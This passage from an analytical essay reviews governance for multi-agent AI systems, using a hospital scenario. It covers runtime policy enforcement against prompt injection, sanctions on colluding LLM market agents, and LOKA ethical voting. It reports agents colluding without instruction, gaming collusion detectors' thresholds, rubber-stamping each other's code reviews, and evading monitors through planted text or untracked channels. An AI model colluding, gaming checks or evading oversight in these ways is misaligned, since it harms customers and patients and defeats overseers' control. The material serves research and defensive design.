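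FORGE cannot determine which parts of its input a model used, so it treats whatever the model writes as dependent on every message in its history. Once the summarizing agent has read a genetic test result, even a note to the institute about parking is treated as containing a health record. This is cautious, but it can stop an agent from completing its work. *APPA* (2026) identifies the same problem in systems that add labels but never remove them, and replaces outright refusal with rules for how the agent may recover and continue. No successful attack was observed in 1,320 guarded test episodes, while utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%.

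### How FORGE performed

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on several kinds of agent.

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five drug-safety agents | Unauthorized database queries in 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
| Five drug-safety agents | Correct answers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Email agent | Leaks of secret files in 5 attacks | 5 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
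| AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer service | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |

The drug-safety test most resembles the hospital's network. Five agents jointly judge whether a type of drug is associated with a health problem, and the policy requires approval before an agent queries a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents usually skipped that step. When FORGE blocked the query, the agent read the notice, obtained approval and tried again, and the average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. But nobody was attacking these agents, and they could clear a block by calling a registration tool, whereas a records agent can't obtain a patient's consent with such a tool.

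The protection was also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the text that tools return. It stopped almost all attacks, but the agent, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, also failed about a fifth more of the harmless tasks. Palumbo and colleagues' policy allows or blocks an action based on whether the user requested that particular action and where its details came from. Under a stricter policy, which forbids any consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time and the agent completed only 33.2% of the harmless tasks.

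In the airline test, enforcement improved the agents' work. Each violation notice names the broken rule, so an agent about to cancel a ticket wrongly could correct itself. The checks also caused little delay, with a median decision time of 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agents' side, when 32 agents ran at once.

Palumbo and colleagues also guarantee that an action the policy forbids will never execute, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts it passes to the policy are accurate.

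### Labels that follow copies

FORGE must identify an action before it can evaluate it. That is difficult when an agent can run any command on a computer, because a call such as "run this script" reveals little about what the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system for this case. The system runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, traces what the command reads and writes, and holds back its network requests. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

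Each file has a sensitivity label that stays with the data when it is copied. In the researchers' example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, which Tether allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command. Tether blocks the second upload because the report now has the inventory's label. A check that examined only the command would treat both uploads alike.

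Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy they used in their tests. One is that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can let data labelled secret leave the local network. Testing could not establish this because it covers only the sequences that someone tries.

But the proofs are about abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", so they protect real files only if Tether correctly translates real commands into those actions. The researchers tested this translation with an adversarial agent. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, which missed some ways of moving data, and never succeeded after they fixed the gaps.

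On two benchmarks of programming and administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that fell within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. A monitor built on a language model, in its default setting, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. Tether would probably do somewhat worse on other tasks, because the researchers refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks. They also report that judging 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other requires reading the content, which no formal monitor can do. For example, an agent that writes a damaging change into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data may flow. Every test also involved a single agent on its own machine, whereas in the hospital the label would have to stay attached to the data as it moved from the records agent's machine to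 the summarizing agent's.

### Approvals and dates that nobody recorded

A rule that depends on earlier events can be checked only if those events were recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing benchmarks provide such records. They fed runs that other researchers had already recorded to MonPoly, an established runtime verification program that checks a sequence of events against rules about order and time. They used five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out.

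The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which harm results from a chain of ordinary-looking calls. But they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general can select cases for a person to review but should not block anything on their own.

The false alarms occurred because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so every risky action looked unapproved and the rules merely detected risky actions. AgentDojo's users give one instruction at the start and have no later chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where simulated customers keep talking to the agent, users gave permission before the agent made a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. The shortage of approvals therefore comes from how researchers built the attack benchmarks,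 and they could fix it.

None of the runs in AgentDojo, STAC or a third benchmark, R-Judge, had timestamps either, so the researchers had to write their own log to test one of their example rules, which allows an export only if consent is at most 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the rule can be expressed, but not how well it would work in a hospital. The researchers propose that every event record twelve things: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, the state before, the state after and the trust domain. The hospital could use the approval number to link each record it sent to a particular consent.

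Better history did make the rules more precise. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against all unapproved transfers flagged 44% of harmless runs. A rule against transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data flagged 24%, while attack detection fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%. But an attacker can also fake history. When the researchers planted text that resembled an account entry, the monitor accepted the payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the monitor to accept a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted text never worked after that, and the detection and false alarm rates did not change. The hospital should treat consent the same way, accepting only the registry's answer to its own query and not a statement in the research agent's message that the patient agreed.

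### Missing labels and unchecked channels

FORGE's second condition, accurate facts, is hard to meet in a hospital. Suppose the scheduling agent may read anything in a shared folder, but a higher-priority ban covers health records. Somebody scans a letter from the genetics laboratory and saves it in the folder as an ordinary PDF.

| Type supplied for the file | Broad permission to read the folder? | Verdict |
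|---|---|---|
| GeneticTestResult | Yes | Prohibit |
| None | No | Default-deny |
| None | Yes | Permit |

The unlabelled letter passes the check even if the ontology is complete and the policy is correct, because the ban applies only to files with a declared type. Denying access by default doesn't help if a broad permission covers the file. Since the engine is deterministic, it will give the same wrong verdict every time. The hospital could permit only files labelled as harmless, but the scheduling agent then couldn't open a bus timetable until someone had labelled it.

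Labels can be wrong even in easy cases. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names and compared the results with their own hand labels for 54 tools. They matched exactly for 47 (87%). In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to detect acknowledgements, also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, so routine calls counted as approvals. Mistaken approvals are more dangerous than false alarms because they disable the rule.

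Free text has no type unless something reads it. Palumbo and colleagues used a language model to do this in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that they divided into separate agents for a user's private life, manager, project team and clients. When the manager's agent asked whether the user was free that week, the personal agent's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed pitch. A FORGE rule passed the draft to the language model, which detected that it gave reasons, so FORGE blocked it. The second draft listed only the free and busy times. A check like this could catch a mutation mentioned in a chatty message about an appointment. But the rule is only as reliable as the model's reading. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that one missed phrase is a privacy breach, and that nobody has yet measured how often the model errs when someone is trying to fool it.

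The other condition, that FORGE intercepts every relevant action, depends on the software around the agent. FORGE covers only the agent frameworks and web libraries that its developers have connected to it, so a tool that opens its own network connection bypasses it. In AgentDojo, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in that test. Tether blocks some of the channels it cannot trace. Neither approach extends to the institute's systems, so the hospital's event graph would not show the research agent forwarding a result to another laboratory.

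### Issuing a duty and getting it done

AgenticRei can guarantee that the duty to notify the patient is created, but not that the records agent carries it out. The agent receives the duty as a line of text, which its model may overlook like any other instruction. If the deadline passes, AgenticRei raises an alert.

Better engineering will not entirely remove this limit. As Sistla and colleagues explain, a runtime monitor can enforce only rules that a run breaks at a definite point. Until the deadline, the agent might still send the notice, so there is nothing to block, and after the deadline, blocking comes too late. Better engineering can, however, produce proof that a notice was sent. Joshi and colleagues plan to have the recipient's system issue a signed receipt, which the engine would match to the duty. The hospital could then list every notice it owed and never sent.

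Some duties can be enforced by banning other actions until the duty is done. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' cases, a coding agent should scan its work for security flaws, and FORGE blocks it from publishing any code until a scan has covered every edit. The hospital could likewise forbid the records agent to send another record while a notice is overdue, but this pressures the agent only if it has more records to send.

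Alternatively, the enforcement software can perform the duty itself. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with SLEEC rules. Its system, SLEEC@run.time, wraps around a machine and runs a loop in which a monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "person nearby", an enforcer works out which duties follow from the rules, and an executor sends the machine the corresponding commands. People can replace the rules while the system is running. In the hospital, such an executor could send the patient's notice without waiting for the records agent.

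De Sanctis and colleagues use the example of a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home to avoid disturbing them with the noise. If the temperature is also above 35 degrees Celsius, which the rule treats as a sign of fire, the duty to fly home lapses. De Sanctis and colleagues describe the process for this one drone and report no measurements, so it is unclear how the loop would work with several agents, let alone agents that the hospital does not control. Although the rule has an ethical purpose, it can still fail when a condition is mislabeled. On a 36-degree summer afternoon with no fire, the temperature condition is still met, so the drone has no duty to fly home when a person is nearby.

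## Sanctions triggered by public evidence

The hospital's checks cannot stop the institute's research agent from forwarding a result. Sanctions can still apply to that agent, because they require only evidence of what an agent did and something that the agent or its owner can lose. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built a system that imposes such sanctions and tested it on simulated firms that collude. The firms' agents can still break the rules, and the system never alters their decisions.

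### A public list of rules and penalties

The system publishes a manifest, a machine-readable file, before the agents make their first decision. The manifest lists the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned or fined, and the permitted moves between them. The researchers call these states and moves a governance graph. The manifest also sets the fine rates, the time limits and the form of the notices that agents receive. The enforcement software can make only the moves listed in the manifest, and it records each one in an append-only log along with a hash of the manifest. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) point out in the companion paper *A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* that a regulator could inspect the manifest without seeing the agents' code.

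The rules use the ABDICO format, which extends a grammar for describing human institutions that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. Each letter in ABDICO stands for one part of a rule.

| Part | In the market | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute: whom the rule binds | Any firm | The records agent |
| oBject: what the action concerns | The firm's output | A health record |
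| Deontic: must, may or must not | Must | Must not |
| aIm: the action | Choose quantities independently | Send outside |
| Condition: when the rule applies | Public data show signs of collusion | The log shows no valid consent |
| Or else: the consequence | Move from active to warned | Move from active to warned |

The "or else" part turns a ban into a sanction. In the market rule, the condition is that collusion is detected, so a firm that colludes without leaving signs in the public data does not trigger it.

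### From detection to suspension

Detection is the job of the Oracle, an ordinary program that applies fixed thresholds and uses no language model. It reads the public record of quantities and market shares and looks for four signals:

- The firms change their output in the same direction at the same time.
- The firms' quantities stay unusually close together for several rounds.
- One firm dominates the market for a product.
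- A firm concentrates its own output on one product.

When the signals cross their thresholds, the Oracle opens a case that cites the rule and the evidence. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false accusations rare and accepted that the Oracle would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

A second program, the Controller, checks whether the manifest allows the proposed move from the firm's current state, and carries it out if so. The penalties rise in steps. A warning is public but costs nothing. A fine takes 35% of the round's profit at first, then 75%, then all of it, with a minimum of $200. A suspension removes the firm from the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds, and sets its output to zero.

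Firms can also recover from sanctions. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds in a row earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. The researchers allowed this because a firm that can never regain its standing has more reason to hide its conduct than to change it.

### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose a firm expects a profit of π_C per round if it colludes and π_N if it competes. Its gain from colluding is Δπ = π_C − π_N. Let p be the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S the loss the firm then expects from fines and suspension. Colluding leaves the firm better off by Δπ − pS on average, so a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if

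pS ≥ Δπ

If collusion gains 100 per round and the chance of a sanction is 0.25, the loss from a sanction has to be at least 400 to offset the gain, because 0.25 × 400 = 100. If the chance falls to 0.125, the loss has to be at least 800.

These figures treat p as the chance of a sanction in a single round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define p over a monitoring window, which may be longer, while their Δπ is the gain from one round. A firm that colludes through a five-round window gains 500 before any sanction, so with the same chance of 0.25 the loss has to reach 2,000. An institution that needs several rounds of evidence before it acts therefore has to impose a larger penalty.

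The condition requires agents to notice the penalty, connect it with what they did, and change their behavior when it no longer benefits them, whether or not they care about the rule.

### The market experiment

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took their market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Two firms each make products A and B, with a limit of 100 units per round. If the firms together make Q units of a product, it sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars. One firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

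If each firm chooses its best response to its rival, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. This Cournot–Nash equilibrium is the competitive benchmark. The firms could instead divide the market, with each leaving one product to its rival. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so in the 2024 experiment, although nobody had told them to and they could not talk to each other.

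The 2026 experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which gives six configurations. The prompt told every agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit and showed it up to 30 rounds of market history and its own notes. Each configuration played 15 runs under each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition:

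- **Ungoverned:** the agents received no rules about competition.
- **Written ban:** the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firm's decisions.
- **Sanctions:** the Oracle and Controller enforced the manifest, and each agent received a notice about its standing every round.

The researchers assigned each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialization exceeded their competitive levels. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, and specialization is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. In competition, a firm puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. A run counts as severe if a firm puts more than about 84% into one product, and very high concentration can also make it severe.

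| Measure | Ungoverned | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialization above competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

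Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, while the written ban lowered it in four and raised it in two. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents did worst under the ban, with a mean tier of 3.60, compared with 2.93 when ungoverned and 2.07 under sanctions. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents improved from 3.20 to 2.40 under the ban. The ban's average effect was small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

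Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and spent 24. Only nine runs had no enforcement action, and in the others the first action took effect at about round five on average. The published penalties therefore rarely deterred firms from the start, and worked mostly by changing what firms did after the Oracle had opened a case.

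### Lower scores without lower prices

The Oracle looks for concentration and specialization, which the collusion tier also measures. A firm can therefore satisfy both the detector and the score by spreading its output more evenly, whether or not its customers pay less. The notices even included the advice to "diversify across commodities". The researchers also chose the fine rates and credit rules by screening candidate manifests for their effect on severe market division, although they collected the reported runs only after fixing that choice.

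The market's demand and costs show how far the tier can differ from the price customers pay. Each row below assumes the two firms mirror each other. The first column gives each firm's output of its cheaper product and its other product.

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit per firm and round | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competition) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (complete division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
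| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 38 and 22 | $70.00 | $1,580 | 0 |

Agents in the 2024 experiment often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion under the tier, even though the price is lower than under competition and the firms earn slightly less. If each firm instead makes 38 units of one product and 22 of the other, they charge the same price as under complete division and still score 0. Concentration and specialization depend only on shares, so firms can cut output of both products in proportion without changing either measure. The Oracle might detect two firms cutting output in the same round, but they could make the cuts gradually or take turns.

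Some specialization also makes sense without collusion, because each firm is better at making one product. Economists have argued about a similar ambiguity in simpler pricing algorithms. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) recounts that some researchers think these algorithms keep prices high by learning to punish rivals who undercut them, while others attribute the high prices to quirks in how the algorithms learn.

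Profit might show whether the sanctioned firms competed harder, but the published figures are inconclusive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that "profit excess" fell from 26.6 to 22.1, a much smaller change than in the tier. These values compare profit from a whole run with competitive profit from a single round, so they mostly reflect the length of a run. Total profit fell by 16%.

Fines probably account for part of that fall. Sanctioned firms earned $13,014 less per run than ungoverned ones. The 427 fines would have cost about $950 per run if each had been the $200 minimum, and about $6,800, or about half the difference, if each had been $1,442, the amount in one of the published notices. The rest could come from competition, suspensions or poor decisions.

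It is also unclear whether the ungoverned firms overcharged at all. Their average total profit equals what competing firms would earn in 27.6 rounds. The paper does not give the length of a run, though one of its notices dates from round 25. If runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the ungoverned firms earned less than competing firms would have. The firms' quantities determine the prices customers paid, so an average price for each condition would show directly whether the firms overcharged. Without that figure, the experiment is good evidence that sanctions stopped firms from dividing the market but weak evidence that customers benefited.

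Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they propose testing manifests against deliberate attempts to do so. Making a manifest public makes gaming harder to prevent, because firms can learn what the detector monitors from the same rules that auditors need to check.

### Telling the fine apart from the notice

Agents subject to sanctions risked fines and also received a notice every round. The notice listed their status, their rival's status and what the Oracle monitored, and explained how to recover. Penalized firms also saw their fine rate and the total they had paid. Agents under the written ban read the same text throughout. The experiment had no condition with only notices or only fines, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two on the agents' behaviour. None of the experiments below reruns the Cournot market with the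 governance graph, but several vary these elements separately.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) uses a market in which firms set prices instead of quantities. Its collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Without regulation, agents given a prompt that encourages high prices reached 0.569. A written warning about monitoring lowered the index to 0.242. A hidden penalty, which the program subtracted from profits without explanation, lowered it to 0.080, and the agents' notes contain no clear sign that they recognized the penalty. Gaming the measure is less of a concern here because the penalty and the index both depend on the price itself, so a firm can escape the penalty only by charging less. The results come from one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs per condition.

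A hidden penalty had much less effect in a different setting. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's coding work. A rule forbids them to approve work without seeing the complete log, but the log is always too long for their message channel. They earn points for approving sound work, so over time they start approving from summaries. Once this habit had formed, Cahyono deducted 10 points for every such approval, which cancelled the whole reward.

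| Model | Both agents approve, no penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

Agents no longer gained more by approving than by refusing, and the penalty was applied every time, so the deterrence condition held. Most agents kept approving anyway. The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect on any model, but a message naming the violation had a large effect on one.

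Differences between the two settings may explain the results. Garra's agents set a price in each of 300 rounds and could learn by trial that a slightly lower price earned more. Cahyono's agents had only four episodes under the penalty, and their memories were full of approvals that had earned points. The notices in the Cournot experiment may also account for much of the effect there. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that agents changed their requests when they were told the size of a cap on a shared resource, although the cap had applied all along.

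The size of the fine matters as well. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that fines set by a language model acting as a "warden" did little in a price-setting market. On a scale where competitive profit is 0 and monopoly profit is 1, profit fell from 0.44 to 0.39 with two firms and rose from 0.15 to 0.31 with three, but the margins of error were too wide for either change to mean much. The paper notes in passing that the Cournot experiment, which it describes as concurrent work, found larger improvements. The two results are compatible because the warden was told to fine as little as possible and took only about 3% to 4% of profits, far below the 35% to 100% in the Cournot manifest.

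Other results in the same paper qualify the finding that a written ban hardly works. In tests with a small DeepSeek model, an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, which hurt both customers and firms. With GPT-5.4, a similar instruction brought prices down to the competitive level. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, a written constitution in the prompt eliminated violations, as did an external guard. A ban's effect evidently depends on the model and the situation, and the Cournot experiment used models from 2025. An owner who relies on a ban would have to retest it with every new model.

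The results could also depend on the number of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), groups of three agents that valued future profit raised prices by 36%, groups of four by 11% and groups of five by 3%. Every market in the Cournot experiment had two firms, the number at which collusion is usually easiest to sustain and each firm's conduct is easiest to watch.

### Leaks that nobody sees

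In the simulated market, every quantity is public, so any collusion on output leaves data the Oracle can read. Collusion is harder to detect in real markets. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), no single firm's records can show whether trading agents are colluding, and most of the evidence comes from simulations. A leak of a genetic test result is even harder to detect, because the violation is a private message between two agents.

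A log of the hospital's outgoing messages would make detection fairly likely for correctly labelled files. Once a result reaches the institute, the hospital has no log of where it is sent next. Suppose forwarding a result to another laboratory is worth 100 to the institute and the chance of discovery is one in a thousand. The deterrence condition then requires an expected loss of 100,000 upon discovery for a single file. A contract could specify such a sum, but the hospital would still have to find out about the transfer and prove it.

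Reading the research agent's reasoning would not reliably fill this gap, even if the institute agreed to share it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models in pricing markets and found that the one whose stated reasoning best matched how it reached its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. Its profits ranged from the competitive level to nearly 80% of the way to the monopoly level, while another model that read its reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout.

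Timing is an even more serious problem. Sanctions in the market began with a warning that carried no penalty, and the first action typically took effect around round five. A few rounds of high prices do limited harm, and the firms can compete properly in the next round. Under the same system in the hospital, the records agent might disclose several patients' results before it faced any penalty, and those disclosures could not be undone. The hospital therefore needs to block the message itself and use sanctions only as a backup for what happens outside its control.

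A fine may not address the cause of a violation. The colluding firms had a profit to protect, but a records agent gains nothing when it sends a file because the scheduling agent wrongly reported consent. A fine would not prevent this mistake, even though in theory any penalty is enough to deter an agent that gains nothing. Penalizing the hospital makes more sense, because the hospital can fix the process that let the agent act on an unverified report.

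Cahyono's experiment supports fixing the cause. Once complete logs could pass through the channel, agents that had formed the habit of approving work from summaries went back to reading the logs, and they approved only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work. Replacing one agent of a pair was less effective. Even with the reward stopped, the remaining agent approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. If the hospital suspended its records agent after a leak but left the scheduling agent with a memory full of requests that skipped the consent check, the scheduling agent might well keep skipping it.

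Graduated sanctions are better suited to the step before disclosure. The hospital could require every outside request for a record to cite a valid consent. If a research agent sends ten requests that don't, the hospital's log will contain ten entries, and no patient's data will have left as long as the records agent refuses them. The hospital could warn the research agent, then limit how often it may ask, then suspend it, and readmit it after a period of correct requests. The research agent might respond by asking through another institute's agent, so the hospital would have to count requests by the organization they originally came from. Suspension would also deprive the study of results from patients who had agreed to take part.

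## Agents voting on whether an action is ethical

Sanctions need a rule that defines the violation, and some cases have no such rule. For example, a hospital's policies may not cover whether to tell a patient's sister that the patient has an inherited mutation. Ranjan, Gupta and Singh (2025), in *LOKA Protocol*, propose letting agents vote through a system called the Decentralized Ethical Consensus Protocol. It is part of LOKA, a larger design for giving agents identities and secure communication. LOKA is a conceptual framework, with prototypes and simulations left to later work, so no experiment shows how well the voting works.

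### How a LOKA vote works

Each agent has an ethics profile, a file that lists ethical principles and gives each one a weight. The sample profile in the paper belongs to a healthcare agent in the EU. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
principles    privacy 0.9, utility 0.6
action        share patient data
decision      deny
urgency       0.4
reputation    0.85
```

Ranjan and colleagues suggest that human ethicists, regulators and the agents themselves could all write and revise these profiles. A vote on a proposed action has four steps:

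1. Each voter compares the action with its profile and votes to approve or deny.
2. The system multiplies the voter's reputation by its urgency to get the weight of its vote.
3. The side with the larger total weight wins.
4. A log records each vote, its weight and the principle behind it.

If neither side has more than 50% of the weight, the decision passes to a person, to the rules of the jurisdiction, or to a rotating committee of trusted agents. But when voters can only approve or deny, this happens only in an exact tie. A 51% majority could therefore release a patient's file without any person looking at the case. A threshold of two thirds would send many more close votes to a person.

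Ranjan and colleagues also want ballots to be secret. They propose homomorphic encryption, which lets a program add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A group of key holders then decrypts only the total. Secret ballots conflict with the log, which lists every agent's vote and reason. If the hospital wants to find out who approved a harmful disclosure, someone must be able to decrypt individual ballots. The published sketch also doesn't check what an encrypted ballot contains, so a voter entitled to a weight of 0.34 could submit 50. LOKA would need one of the existing cryptographic methods for proving that a hidden number is within the allowed range.

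### Running the published code

One of the paper's short Python programs handles voting. An agent approves if the first principle in its profile has a weight above 0.5 and otherwise denies, regardless of the proposed action. In the sample profile, the first principle is privacy, at 0.9, so the program approves sharing the patient's data, although the profile lists the decision as "deny". The log would then record privacy as the reason for the approval.

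Another program lets up to five delegates decide quickly for the other agents. It counts identical proposals, but each proposal contains the name of the agent that made it, so no two match. With the three sample agents, every proposal ties at one vote, and the one Python selects can change from one run to the next. The program also ranks candidates by reputation and uses their ethical scores only to break ties. The sample agent with the highest ethical score, 0.92, ranks last because it has the lowest reputation.

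These are slips in illustrative code, and they don't count against the idea of voting. A programmer could repair the delegate program by removing the names. The voting program needs more work, because it has to determine whether an action helps or harms privacy, and how much, before it can use the weights. People who write semantic policies face the same problem of interpretation, but here every voter has to solve it.

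### Who sets urgency and reputation

Suppose the code works and three agents vote on sending the genetic test result.

| Voter | Vote | Reputation | Urgency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Approve | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.810 |
| Records agent | Deny | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.340 |
| Scheduling agent | Deny | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.352 |

The research agent wins the vote by 0.81 to 0.692. It has 54% of the weight, so no person reviews the decision. The three reputations are nearly equal, so the outcome depends on urgency. If the research agent's urgency were also 0.4, its vote would weigh 0.36 and the result would stay in the hospital.

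Ranjan and colleagues describe urgency as a property of the task, but their program stores a separate figure for each agent. Urgency can change the winner only when these figures differ, because equal figures would scale both totals equally. The design does not specify who sets them. If each owner sets its own, the institute can win more votes by claiming that the study visit is tomorrow.

An urgent deadline doesn't make a voter more likely to be right about consent. In *Jury Theorems*, a review of mathematical work on group decisions, Dietrich and Spiekermann report that when voters err independently, the best weights depend on each voter's competence. Urgency would be better used to decide how soon a vote closes than how much each vote counts.

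Reputation is a more sensible way to weight votes if it reflects a record of good judgment. LOKA's related ethical score draws on audit records, credentials and ratings by other agents. One difficulty is that the sample files must use different scales, since one gives an agent a reputation of 4.7 and another gives 0.85.

Ratings in existing agent networks are easy to manipulate. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a public registry where almost anyone can rate an agent, on three blockchains. On each blockchain, one extra top rating was enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100, and it cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. The registry also accepts enormous numbers, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average to zero from 99.9 across 1,552 ratings. The registry's specification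 warns against using the raw average and relies on other services to select trustworthy reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

Better designs can make manipulation expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a service provider by tracing payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similar buyers' choices. But a provider with loyal customers may still be a poor judge of whether a patient's consent covers a disclosure.

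### One owner with many voters

An owner can also gain influence by running more agents and posing as many independent parties, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. LOKA lets agents create and manage their own identifiers without a central identity provider. Checking digital signatures can reveal that two votes came from the same key, but not whether different keys belong to different owners.

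Giving newcomers little weight only partly helps. Suppose new agents start with a reputation of 0.05 and claim an urgency of 0.9, so each vote weighs 0.045. Sixteen of them together weigh 0.72, enough to outvote the hospital's two agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a system with low starting weights in which newcomers must wait to gain influence, but it acknowledges that a patient attacker can create thousands of agents and wait. The risk of losing an agent's reputation may not deter its owner either. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an owner could sacrifice that reputation for one large gain and then return under a new identity.

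This already seems to happen. Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' accounts got their first funds, and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on the three blockchains as coordinated fake identities. A shared source of funds doesn't prove a shared owner, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers linked the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. Running many agents is harmless on a social network, but it could decide the outcome of a vote that counted each agent.

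The hospital could instead give one vote to each organization on a fixed list, however many agents it runs. Someone would then have to check that the organizations are really separate, which would bring back the central authority that LOKA tries to avoid.

### When a majority judges better than one voter

Even with honest voters and fair weights, a vote helps find the right answer only if the group judges better than its members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that it does if the question has a correct answer, each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently. A larger majority is then more reliable, and the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

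Suppose nine agents judge whether a consent form covers a disclosure, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least five of them err:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(9, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9

Suppose nine agents vote on whether an action is ethical, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If the nine always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent. If their errors are independent but each agent is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 73% of the time, more often than a single agent.

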